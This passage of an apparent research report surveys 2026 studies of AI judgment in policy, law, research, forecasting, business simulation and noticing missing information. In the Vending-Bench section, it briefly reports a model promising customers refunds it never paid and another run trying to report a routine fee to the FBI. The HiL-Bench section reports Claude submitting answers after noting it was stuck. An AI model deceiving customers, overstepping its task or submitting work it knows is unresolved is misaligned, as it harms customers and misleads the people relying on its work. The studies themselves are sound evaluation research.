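General models also rate official documents too highly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews each member country's economy, usually every year, and its staff write an Article IV report on the results. IMF economists have rated how well these reports cover the links between the financial system and the wider economy. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, put the economists' questions to several GPT models. On reports from 2024, the more advanced models agreed with the economists on 71% to 75%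 of ratings and on 76% to 81% of yes-or-no questions. Ratings counted as agreeing if both were high or both were low, which is easier than matching an exact score. The models gave higher ratings than the economists, distinguished less between good and bad reports, and struggled most with open-ended questions.

GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4o, but scaling may explain only part of the improvement. Ganum and Atashbar attribute a significant part of it to their rewritten instructions, which added examples of high and low ratings and the economists' reasons for them. A model that gives low ratings only after seeing a few examples of them lacked information at least as much as ability. GPT-5 was the newest model they tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

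In law, experts often disagree, which limits how far ahead of the models they can be. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) put 14 questions about leanings towards one view of law or another to human annotators and to models. On the five questions where people agreed most, they agreed with one another in 76% to 81% of pairings, and the models agreed with people almost as often. On the two where people agreed least, both figures were close to 50%. When people are evenly split, a person can't predict what others will say much better than a model can.

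*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts apply in many kinds of case. The models came fairly close to the typical human answer. They differed detectably from people on 19 of the questions, but by a wide margin on only four. One of those four concerned the detention of immigrants, where a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. The models' answers also varied less than people's did. That matters little to a judge who wants to know what the typical person thinks, but it would matter a great deal if copies of a model replaced a jury.

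Models may also default to the outcome a court usually reaches. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of free expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that its model tended to give the majority outcome. It would therefore go wrong on the minority of cases where a restriction on speech was justified, which are the cases where a court most needs judgment. The study also used models to grade legal reasoning. These graders agreed with each other far more than with trained annotators, and they were too generous on the hardest step, deciding whether a restriction was proportionate to its aim. Anthropic's Claude judge could have a similar weakness, and having a second model check its verdicts might not reveal it.

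The most recent legal test is more favourable to the models. *JusticeAxis* (October 2026) sorts each model's answers by whether they are closest to a reference judgment, a rigid application of the rules, or discretion with no legal basis. Gemini 3.8 Flash was closest to the reference judgment in about 91% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 84%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, was closest to it in 34% of cases and to baseless discretion in 45%. Because these models come from different companies and differ in size, the figures don't measure progress between generations, but they do show that language models aren't inherently too rigid or too loose.

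*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) covers tasks close to a caseworker's own job. It reports on work with a large Canadian child welfare agency, where caseworkers write a plan with goals for each family and then keep running notes. Models could trace how themes developed through a family's notes, but they could not reliably identify which notes were relevant to the goals, and they did worse as cases became more complex. The researchers attribute this to the discretion that social workers exercise, and conclude that models should support caseworkers' decisions without replacing them. Discretion is only one possible explanation for the failure. The study appeared in January 2026, so its models are old by now, and nobody knows how they would have done after training on a few thousand notes that caseworkers had already sorted.

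### Doing research that a field would accept

Agents have done badly when they had to produce research to a field's standard, which is harder than recognising good work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

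The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. The authors found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too soon and wrote papers about negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

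Each agent could ask a second AI system to review its drafts. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But it mixed fatal objections with trivial ones, and the agents couldn't tell which ones a NeurIPS reviewer would care about and treated them much alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but dull. When one outside reviewing tool liked an early draft, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

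The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers also had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The study shows that the agents fell short of the conference's standard, but it doesn't measure a capability gap between agents and humans, because no human researcher tried the same questions in six days. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the two projects and ran into nearly all the same problems, although it did find a real dataset to work with. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and other newer models.

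In *Hedging the Singularity*, the economist Andrew Chen (2026) compares two of his own attempts to have AI write the same finance paper, about whether investors buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their income to AI. In April 2025, he had to lead a chatbot through the paper one prompt at a time, which he calls highly impractical. By July 2026, he could give agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a page-and-a-half outline, and after about five rounds of writing and automatic testing they had a mostly complete paper with few errors.

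The judgment calls had improved much less. Chen says the writing is still below top-journal standard, and he repeats his 2025 complaint that AI does not write carefully about economic effects that the paper's model leaves out. When he gave the agents a good referee report, they could suggest sensible changes but couldn't turn them into a coherent revision, so he outlined the revision himself. They also missed an error in a proposition he had given them. This is one person's opinion of his own project, and both his method and the AI models changed between the two attempts. Still, it is a rare report on the same task at two dates, and it describes rapid technical progress while the gap in judgment narrowed little, if at all.

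Agents do far better when a score tells them whether they have succeeded. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also used Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed at the NeurIPS questions. Their agents had to find training methods that would cure smaller models of ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Several benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

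$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark it had failed and try again, whereas the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. However, the methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

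Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This result counts more directly against the need for human guidance, because choosing an approach is part of research taste. But people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and all the agents drew on a good deal of human judgment by reading the same survey of earlier research. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour in a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. People picked the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents then recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two researchers had recovered in a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

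The same model failed on two open questions and succeeded on seven scored ones. That is too few cases to be sure why, but the obvious explanation is that an agent can learn from a benchmark which failures matter, while at NeurIPS it had to know that for itself. If so, people could keep an important role by designing the benchmarks, at least until models learn to do that too. Some work may be impossible to score. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research on making AI systems safe includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice.

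### The dispute over the president's economists

In late 2026 economists began to argue about whether AI could do their work at the Council of Economic Advisers, the small office that advises the American president. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council under Barack Obama, said that if he ran it today he would use AI systems instead of hiring 20 economists, according to a column in Mint by Claudia Sahm, a former Council economist. He thought the chair's job was safe. After objections, Sahm writes, he called for a "skeleton staff" and said that AI could do most of what the junior staff did.

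Sahm replies that Furman focuses on the tasks and forgets the mission, which is above all to stop bad ideas. She recalls that Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, was proudest of a memo he wrote there against widening the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. In her experience, junior staff are often the best at noticing when something doesn't make sense, because they haven't yet absorbed all the profession's assumptions. She says AI models tend not to call out bad ideas.

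Neither offers a test, and both argue from experience of an office they know well. The generous ratings that general models gave to research pitches and IMF reports give some support to Sahm's last claim. But the AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment rejected draft after draft, so models can be harsh when asked for a review, though a president's adviser has to object without being asked.

Her other argument is mainly about independence rather than ability. Many of the Council's staff economists are on leave from universities or on loan from the Federal Reserve, so they have less to lose than political appointees by saying no. A better model would not supply that independence, since the White House would choose the model and write its instructions.

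## Tests of predicting consequences in organisations and societies

An adviser who wants to stop a bad idea usually has to say what it would cause. The caseworker did this when she objected that the 14-day deadline would overwhelm the appeals office. Predicting such consequences is hard for people as well as for models.

### Why feedback is scarce

Suppose the agency shortens the deadline anyway and appeals rise by 30% over the next year. The deadline may be the cause, but rents also went up that year, and a charity began helping people to appeal. If $Y_1$ is the number of appeals with the new deadline and $Y_0$ is the number there would have been with the old one, the effect of the change is

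$$\tau = Y_1 - Y_0$$

and the agency only ever sees $Y_1$.

People may also react to the prediction. If the appeals office believes the caseworker and hires temporary staff, the backlog never appears and her prediction looks wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that in some cases no single forecast can be correct, because the forecast changes the outcome. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response, as climate scientists do when they project temperatures under several pollution scenarios. But events can then test only the forecast for the response people chose.

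A model has little data for learning to predict the effects of an organisation's decisions. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and a coding agent can get them by running its program against a set of tests thousands of times in an afternoon. An agent that predicts the effect of an agency's new deadline gets one result after a year, and that result also reflects everything else that happened. It gets no result for the option the agency rejected. An agency that made ten such changes a year would have a hundred examples after a decade, but its rules and software would have changed by then.

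This shortage doesn't by itself favour people, since the caseworker has also seen only a few deadlines change. Her advantage may be mostly the information she gets from talking to claimants and the appeals office.

Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, describe the problems that can arise when an organisation introduces an AI tool. They combined fieldwork in England with a review of 22 studies that followed such tools over time, and sorted the problems into eleven types. One hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while it was introducing a warning system, so the system's inputs no longer fitted the scale it was designed for. Another tool wrote patient histories that doctors rarely saw, because overworked nurses couldn't print and deliver them. In child welfare, some caseworkers cared about immediate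 danger, while their tool predicted the long-term risk that a family would be referred again. Testing the tools' accuracy on old records would not have revealed any of these three problems.

The fieldwork produced the clearest example of confusing prediction with cause. A programme to prevent falls among older adults used a tool that estimated each person's risk, and staff tried to work out which services to offer from the factors that most influenced the estimates. But services couldn't change those factors. Age, for instance, predicts falls, but no service can lower it. Reinmund and colleagues don't blame all such problems on careless designers, since users also improvise in ways nobody planned. Much of their evidence concerns tools built to make one kind of prediction, so it doesn't show how well a current agent would foresee these problems.

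### Forecasting real events

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking whether some event will happen within a few months. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If $f$ is the forecaster's probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is $(f - o)^2$. For a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the appeals backlog will pass three months by June:

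- if it does, the score is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$;
- if it doesn't, the score is $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$.

A lower Brier score is better, and forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the average score $b$ into a "Brier Index" of $(1 - \sqrt{b}) \times 100$, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50.

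The index is now the main measure on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that takes half its questions from prediction markets and half from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model. In early 2026 they led the best AI systems by 70.6 to 67.9, and a straight-line projection of the models' past scores predicted parity in May 2027, give or take about a year. Parity seems to have come sooner. In July the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, scored slightly higher than superforecasters on the market questions, which often concern one-off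 events.

The human side of this comparison is weak because the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from that round to questions they never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares continuously improving machines with human performance at one point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also complained that many questions about weather, sport and finance depend more on access to data than on judgment.

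Another problem with the market questions is that entrants can see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) calculates that a forecaster who just submitted that price would score about 70.9. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system scored about five and six points higher than that, but neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of entries Dominus tested. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Systems that can search the news would presumably do better without a price than these did. But there is no market for the benefits agency's appeals backlog, so the agent there would have to make its predictions without a market price.

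Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has more recently compared a team of the best AI forecasting systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides from the bots. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
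| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

After the fourth tournament, Metaculus saw no clear trend in the gap between AI and the professionals. The gap could have looked stable, because professionals had stayed ahead in all four tournaments over a year in which developers kept releasing new models. In the next tournament, the gap almost disappeared. In February 2026, while that tournament was still running, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals in mid-2027.

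Better models are only part of the explanation. For the first time, none of Metaculus's own plain bots, which combine a standard prompt with a news search, made the top ten. The leaders added several kinds of research, and the winner also combined repeated runs. Individual bots still haven't caught up with the professionals. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score than any single bot on the 99 shared questions.

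In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, notes that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only four months. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

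The same article suggests that progress has been rapid partly because developers can give a bot a snapshot of old data, ask it about events that have since happened, and rerun the test with different instructions as often as they like. Event forecasting therefore has much of the feedback that predictions about a new deadline lack.

Predicting consequences may also need less judgment than people assumed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut for analysis that would take too long. Its author previously thought that models would be held back because they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living. The forecasting company Preseen has an agent that doesn't need the shortcut. For one question, it read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. The author works with Preseen, so he has a stake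 in the claim, but if he is right, an agent could match the caseworker's predictions without acquiring her feel for the office.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting the result of an experiment comes closer to consequence modelling, because an experiment measures what an action does. Researchers randomly assign people to get a treatment or not, so the two groups differ on average only in the treatment. The untreated group's average outcome stands in for the treated group's missing $Y_0$.

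In 2024 Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could hardly have been in its training data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 has often been more reliable than human experts on the direction and relative strength of effects. The limit to relative strength is important because a model that predicted every effect to be twice its true size would still have a perfect correlation. The same review describes a 2025 study in which models could predict the outcomes of economic field experiments but had blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms.

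Models can learn from old experiments too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's answers matched the spread of human answers 26% better than those of the model they started from, and 13% better than those of the much larger GPT-4o. So the shortage of feedback is much less severe where researchers have run experiments and published the data.

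However, a simulation can match people's answers closely and still get a treatment's effect wrong. Suppose 58% of an untreated group support a policy, and 62% of those who read a message about it do. A simulation that gives 60% for both groups looks realistic because it is only two points off each time, but it predicts no effect when the true effect is four points. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in data from several social science experiments. Models whose simulated answers were similarly realistic differed widely in how well they estimated effects, and choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates less accurate. Kolluri and colleagues' improvement in matching answers may therefore overstate how much better their model predicts treatment effects.

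Most of these experiments measure what people say shortly after reading something. The agency could use a model like this to compare two versions of a letter. The deadline's effects are harder to predict, because the harm comes through a longer queue at the appeals office, and even a proper trial could miss it. If half the claimants got 14 days and half got 28, both groups would wait in the same queue for their appeals, so comparing them would show no difference in waiting times, however long the queue became.

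### Running a small business

A shop's customers and suppliers react to what the manager does, and the results come back within weeks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulated this kind of business in early 2025 with Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But some of its runs went badly wrong, and in one it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

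A second edition simulates a whole year. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score in November 2025, with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs had no human players this time, but estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. These scores predate the latest models. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising customers refunds and not paying them, which would get a real shop into trouble. This was profitable in the simulation because customers could not complain to a regulator or warn other people.

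Real customers were harder to deal with. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked for them. By December, newer Claude models with better tools and stricter procedures were mostly making a profit. But they were still easy to talk into mistakes. One was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

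Agents improved in both projects, but neither provides much evidence about how they compare with people. A single attempt by one person is too little for a human baseline, and no person ran the office shop for comparison. Anthropic changed the shop's tools as well as the model, so the shop's recovery wasn't due to scaling alone.

### Estimating what past policies did

Economists often try to estimate $Y_0$ for policies already adopted, for example by comparing places that adopted a rule with similar places that didn't. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich has AI agents do this with public data in a programme called Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE). In one paper, the agents found that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially lowered investment in construction.

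According to another Economist article, republished by the Hindustan Times, Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague, Olaf Willner, had an AI verifier check 1,000 of these papers for mistakes. It found mistakes in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors were bad enough to invalidate the paper's main result. The project warns people not to use the papers for policy.

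For comparison, The Economist asked Refine, a firm that checks research, to examine 100 papers by human economists. Refine picked them at random from those that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. It examined them with several AI models, and a human reviewer then checked the papers for serious errors. The check flagged 4,158 issues, but only about one paper in ten had a grave error.

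According to the article, the 84% and 10% figures are not directly comparable. Only an AI verifier, which may raise false alarms, checked the APE papers, whereas a person could discard false alarms in Refine's check. The two teams may also have used different thresholds for a serious error. In addition, the economists' papers had already passed peer review at journals that reject nearly all submissions, whereas the 1,000 APE papers were the agents' unscreened output. A fairer comparison would give the same checker a mix of APE papers and economists' unpublished drafts without revealing which was which.

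Other evidence in the article suggests that the agents have problems beyond carelessness. A separate comparison found that APE papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas rather than their execution. Agents can also try hundreds of ways of analysing the data until one gives a striking result. Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell calculate that guarding against this would take about 7,000 robustness checks per paper, compared with 50 for a human author.

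The one result that compares successive models favours AI. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI agents reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. When the results differed from the originals, the difference was due to the AI about as often as to the human authors. With better models, a larger share of the differences was due to the human authors. But the agents were given the method, so the test did not cover choosing a believable stand-in for $Y_0$, which is much of the difficulty.

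Reliable estimates of this kind would help with the shortage of feedback, because developers could train models on thousands of past policies with known effects. But if severe errors are anywhere near as common as the verifier found, the models would often learn from wrong answers.

### Predicting what one's own decision will cause

Forecasting an event is a different task from predicting what a decision will cause, and even a question that mentions the decision may not capture the difference. Imagine asking a forecaster how many appeals there will be if the agency shortens its deadline. An agency is more likely to shorten deadlines when it is short of money, and an agency short of money also has fewer staff who make more mistakes. The forecaster could rightly expect more appeals even if the deadline did no harm at all. In symbols, she has answered with

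$$P(Y \mid A)$$

the chance of outcome $Y$ given that action $A$ happens, while the agency wants

$$P(Y \mid do(A))$$

the chance of $Y$ if it takes the action and leaves everything else as it was. Researchers call the first a conditional forecast and the second a causal one.

Models have a poor record even on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute tested AI systems on such questions and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts there thought that current systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute was working on a new benchmark. FutureSearch already offers conditional forecasts, but its customer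 guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, directs customers to a separate tool when the condition is their own choice.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because real data seldom show what would have happened under a different setting (*WhatIf-Bench*, 2026). Researchers therefore use simulated worlds, where they can load a saved game, change one thing and play out both versions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building a civilisation. In one pilot, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about a change to a republic made its forecasts much less accurate than if it had ignored the change. A dummy condition made almost no difference, so the wording of the question did not cause the drop. The researchers stress that these pilots are not yet a finished benchmark.

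A larger test from October, *CivWorldBench* (2026), compared eleven models in simulated worlds with several competing players. Most predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance but predicted its size poorly. The agency needs to know the size, because it could absorb 5% more appeals but not 50% more. The models that were best at ordinary forecasting were not consistently the best at predicting the effects of interventions. If the same is true outside games, the wins on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup are weak evidence that a model can foresee what a new rule will do.

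Tests on real interventions are rare. *InterveneBench* (2026) tests reasoning about interventions in real social systems, but it also tests the design of studies to measure them, which is a somewhat different skill. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) is closer to what the agency needs. It uses five real policy changes to the crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Models and twelve people who knew the system received the same materials and predicted whether various kinds of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. But all 40 questions concern these five changes, so a few lucky guesses about one policy could change a score substantially. The right answers also depend on a statistical estimate of what would have happened without each change.

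No good test yet compares current models with experienced staff at predicting how a decision will affect the staff's own organisation, let alone over several model generations. An agency could run one by collecting predictions about the 14-day deadline from the caseworker, her colleagues, and both old and new models, then introducing the deadline at ten of its twenty offices, picked at random. If each office had its own appeals queue, the difference between the two groups of offices after a year would be a fair estimate of the deadline's effect, including its effect on the backlog. Telling skill from luck would take many such changes, though, and few agencies introduce new rules this way.

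## Tests of noticing problems nobody has pointed out

Whoever writes a forecasting question has already chosen what the model should think about. Before anyone could ask how many appeals a shorter deadline would cause, someone had to suspect that it would affect appeals. Nobody had asked the caseworker such a question when she held back the forty letters with identical housing costs.

### Sensing, locating and confirming

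Her discovery took three steps: sensing, locating and confirming. She sensed a problem when she began to suspect that something was wrong with the batch. An hour later she located it in the housing costs. She could then confirm that it was an error by comparing the letters with the claimants' leases.

Researchers mostly test whether models can confirm a suspected problem. They need an answer key, so they start from a fault they already know about, and they usually ask about it directly. When they ask a model whether a particular proof is valid, they have already suggested that something may be wrong and narrowed down where to look.

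Test designers also make faults far more common than they are at work. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty batches and 10% of sound ones. If a share $p$ of all batches is faulty, the chance that a flagged batch really is faulty is

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

In a test where half the batches are faulty, 89% of the reviewer's warnings are correct, so the reviewer looks excellent. In an office where one batch in 200 is faulty, only 4% of them are correct. The reviewer then raises about 25 false alarms for every real fault it catches, and staff would soon stop reading its warnings.

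### Agents that have to ask

The most direct test of whether agents notice gaps is *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026), from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. It uses 300 tasks from existing benchmarks. Half are repairs and additions to real software, and half are questions to answer from a database. The researchers hid "blockers" in each task, typically three to five, which an agent can resolve only by asking a person.

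Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% involve missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% involve ambiguity, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East" that doesn't list them. The remaining 22% involve contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, a language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets a blocker, the colleague gives the answer; otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model did well on it when given every answer. So when an agent fails, a lack of coding skill is seldom the main reason.

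Most blockers become apparent only after the agent has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the instructions for the database tasks but no access to the database, the share of blockers it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%.

An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct. A separate score, Ask-F1, measures how well it asks. If $P$ is the share of its questions that target a real blocker and $R$ is the share of blockers it resolves, then

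$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers, $R$ is 0.8 but $P$ is only 0.08, so the score is about 0.15.

With full information, models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the software tasks. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, the best results were 38% and 12%. The paper's results for individual models differ slightly from these summary figures:

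| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: blockers resolved | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Software: blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

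The pass rates somewhat understate how well the agents notice problems, because one unresolved blocker fails the whole task. An agent that independently noticed each blocker 80% of the time would clear all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. The shares of blockers resolved are a better guide, but they are also low. Trinh and colleagues think software tasks were harder because models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with the usual choice without recognising it as a gap.

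Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures and found that the model families failed in different ways. GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs, and being able to ask questions hardly changed their behaviour. Claude was better at recognising that it was stuck but often didn't act on it. In 45% of what the researchers call its alignment failures, it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Gemini asked broad, poorly aimed questions on the database tasks, though the answers helped it a good deal. On the software tasks it asked less and benefited less.

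The drop in pass rates, which the researchers call a "judgment gap", compares each model with itself under two conditions. It doesn't show that models are less capable than people, since experienced engineers might also overlook some of the blockers. The benchmark also tests only part of sensing, because every task contains blockers and the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available. At work, many tasks would have no blockers, and an agent would have to tell which ones those were.

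### What happened to the scores by October

Later that spring, the Scale researchers tried the tasks in commercial coding tools, whose built-in instructions affect how readily an agent asks questions (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *HiL-Dynamics*). OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed only 7% of tasks with its default settings. When the researchers gave it a separate question tool and firmer instructions, including a warning that it would fail if it did not ask, it asked about nine times as many questions and passed 53%. Similar changes raised the pass rate of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. Much of the gap for GPT-5.5 therefore came from its set-up rather than its ability. But a person who tells an agent that it must ask already suspects that something is missing, and so has done part of the noticing for it.

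Scale also keeps a public ranking, so HiL-Bench is one of the few tests of noticing with results from more than one date. In early June, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with about 28% across both kinds of task, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 24%. On 22 October, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led with about 80%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 67% and GPT-6 Astra with 65%. Muse Wonder's score is within the 75% to 89% range that the April models reached when they had all the information.

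The October summary reports a score of 79.67% without naming the measure. That score matches 239 passes out of 300, which fits the pass rate used in June. If the measure were Ask-F1 instead, the best earlier score for comparison would be 44%, and the improvement would still be large.

Another reason for caution is that 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones, although Scale says it features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Meta also has close ties to Scale. It bought almost half of the company in 2025, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, is Meta's chief AI officer (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI has no such tie, though, and GPT-6 Astra's score is more than twice the best score in June, so this gap was not stable, whatever the cause.

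Trinh and Elfeki's paper ends by claiming that there will always be a human in the loop, because some context exists only in people's heads. A high score on the benchmark doesn't contradict this, since even an agent that always asks when it should still needs someone to supply information, such as which pit stops count as quick. But that person can wait to be asked and no longer has to check the agent's work for bad guesses.

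### A flaw that stood for forty years

Finding an error in a published proof is a purer test of ability, because everything needed is in the paper. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave several AI systems four published economics papers, each containing an error that he had helped to find or correct. He asked whether each paper's key result was right, then pressed the systems on the weak point.

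The best-known of the four is Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. In one step of the proof, Tirole claims that once a term for dividends has shrunk to zero, the interest rate must settle at a particular long-run value. Toda and his co-author Pham realised that the interest rate might instead rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to zero. They published the correction in May 2026, more than forty years after the original.

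Every system accepted the result at first. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro flagged a lack of rigour, but in a different part of the proof. Toda then told it that he didn't see why the interest rate had to settle. After that single hint, it agreed that the step was unjustified, and a few prompts later it had built and fully proved a counterexample different from the published one. Claude Opus 4.8 conceded the gap after several challenges but couldn't construct a valid counterexample. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept defending the step with new arguments until Toda uploaded the correction.

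Toda concludes that AI makes a suspected flaw easier to check but does not yet reliably replace the person who suspects it. In this report's terms, he did the sensing and locating, and ChatGPT did the confirming, probably faster than he could have.

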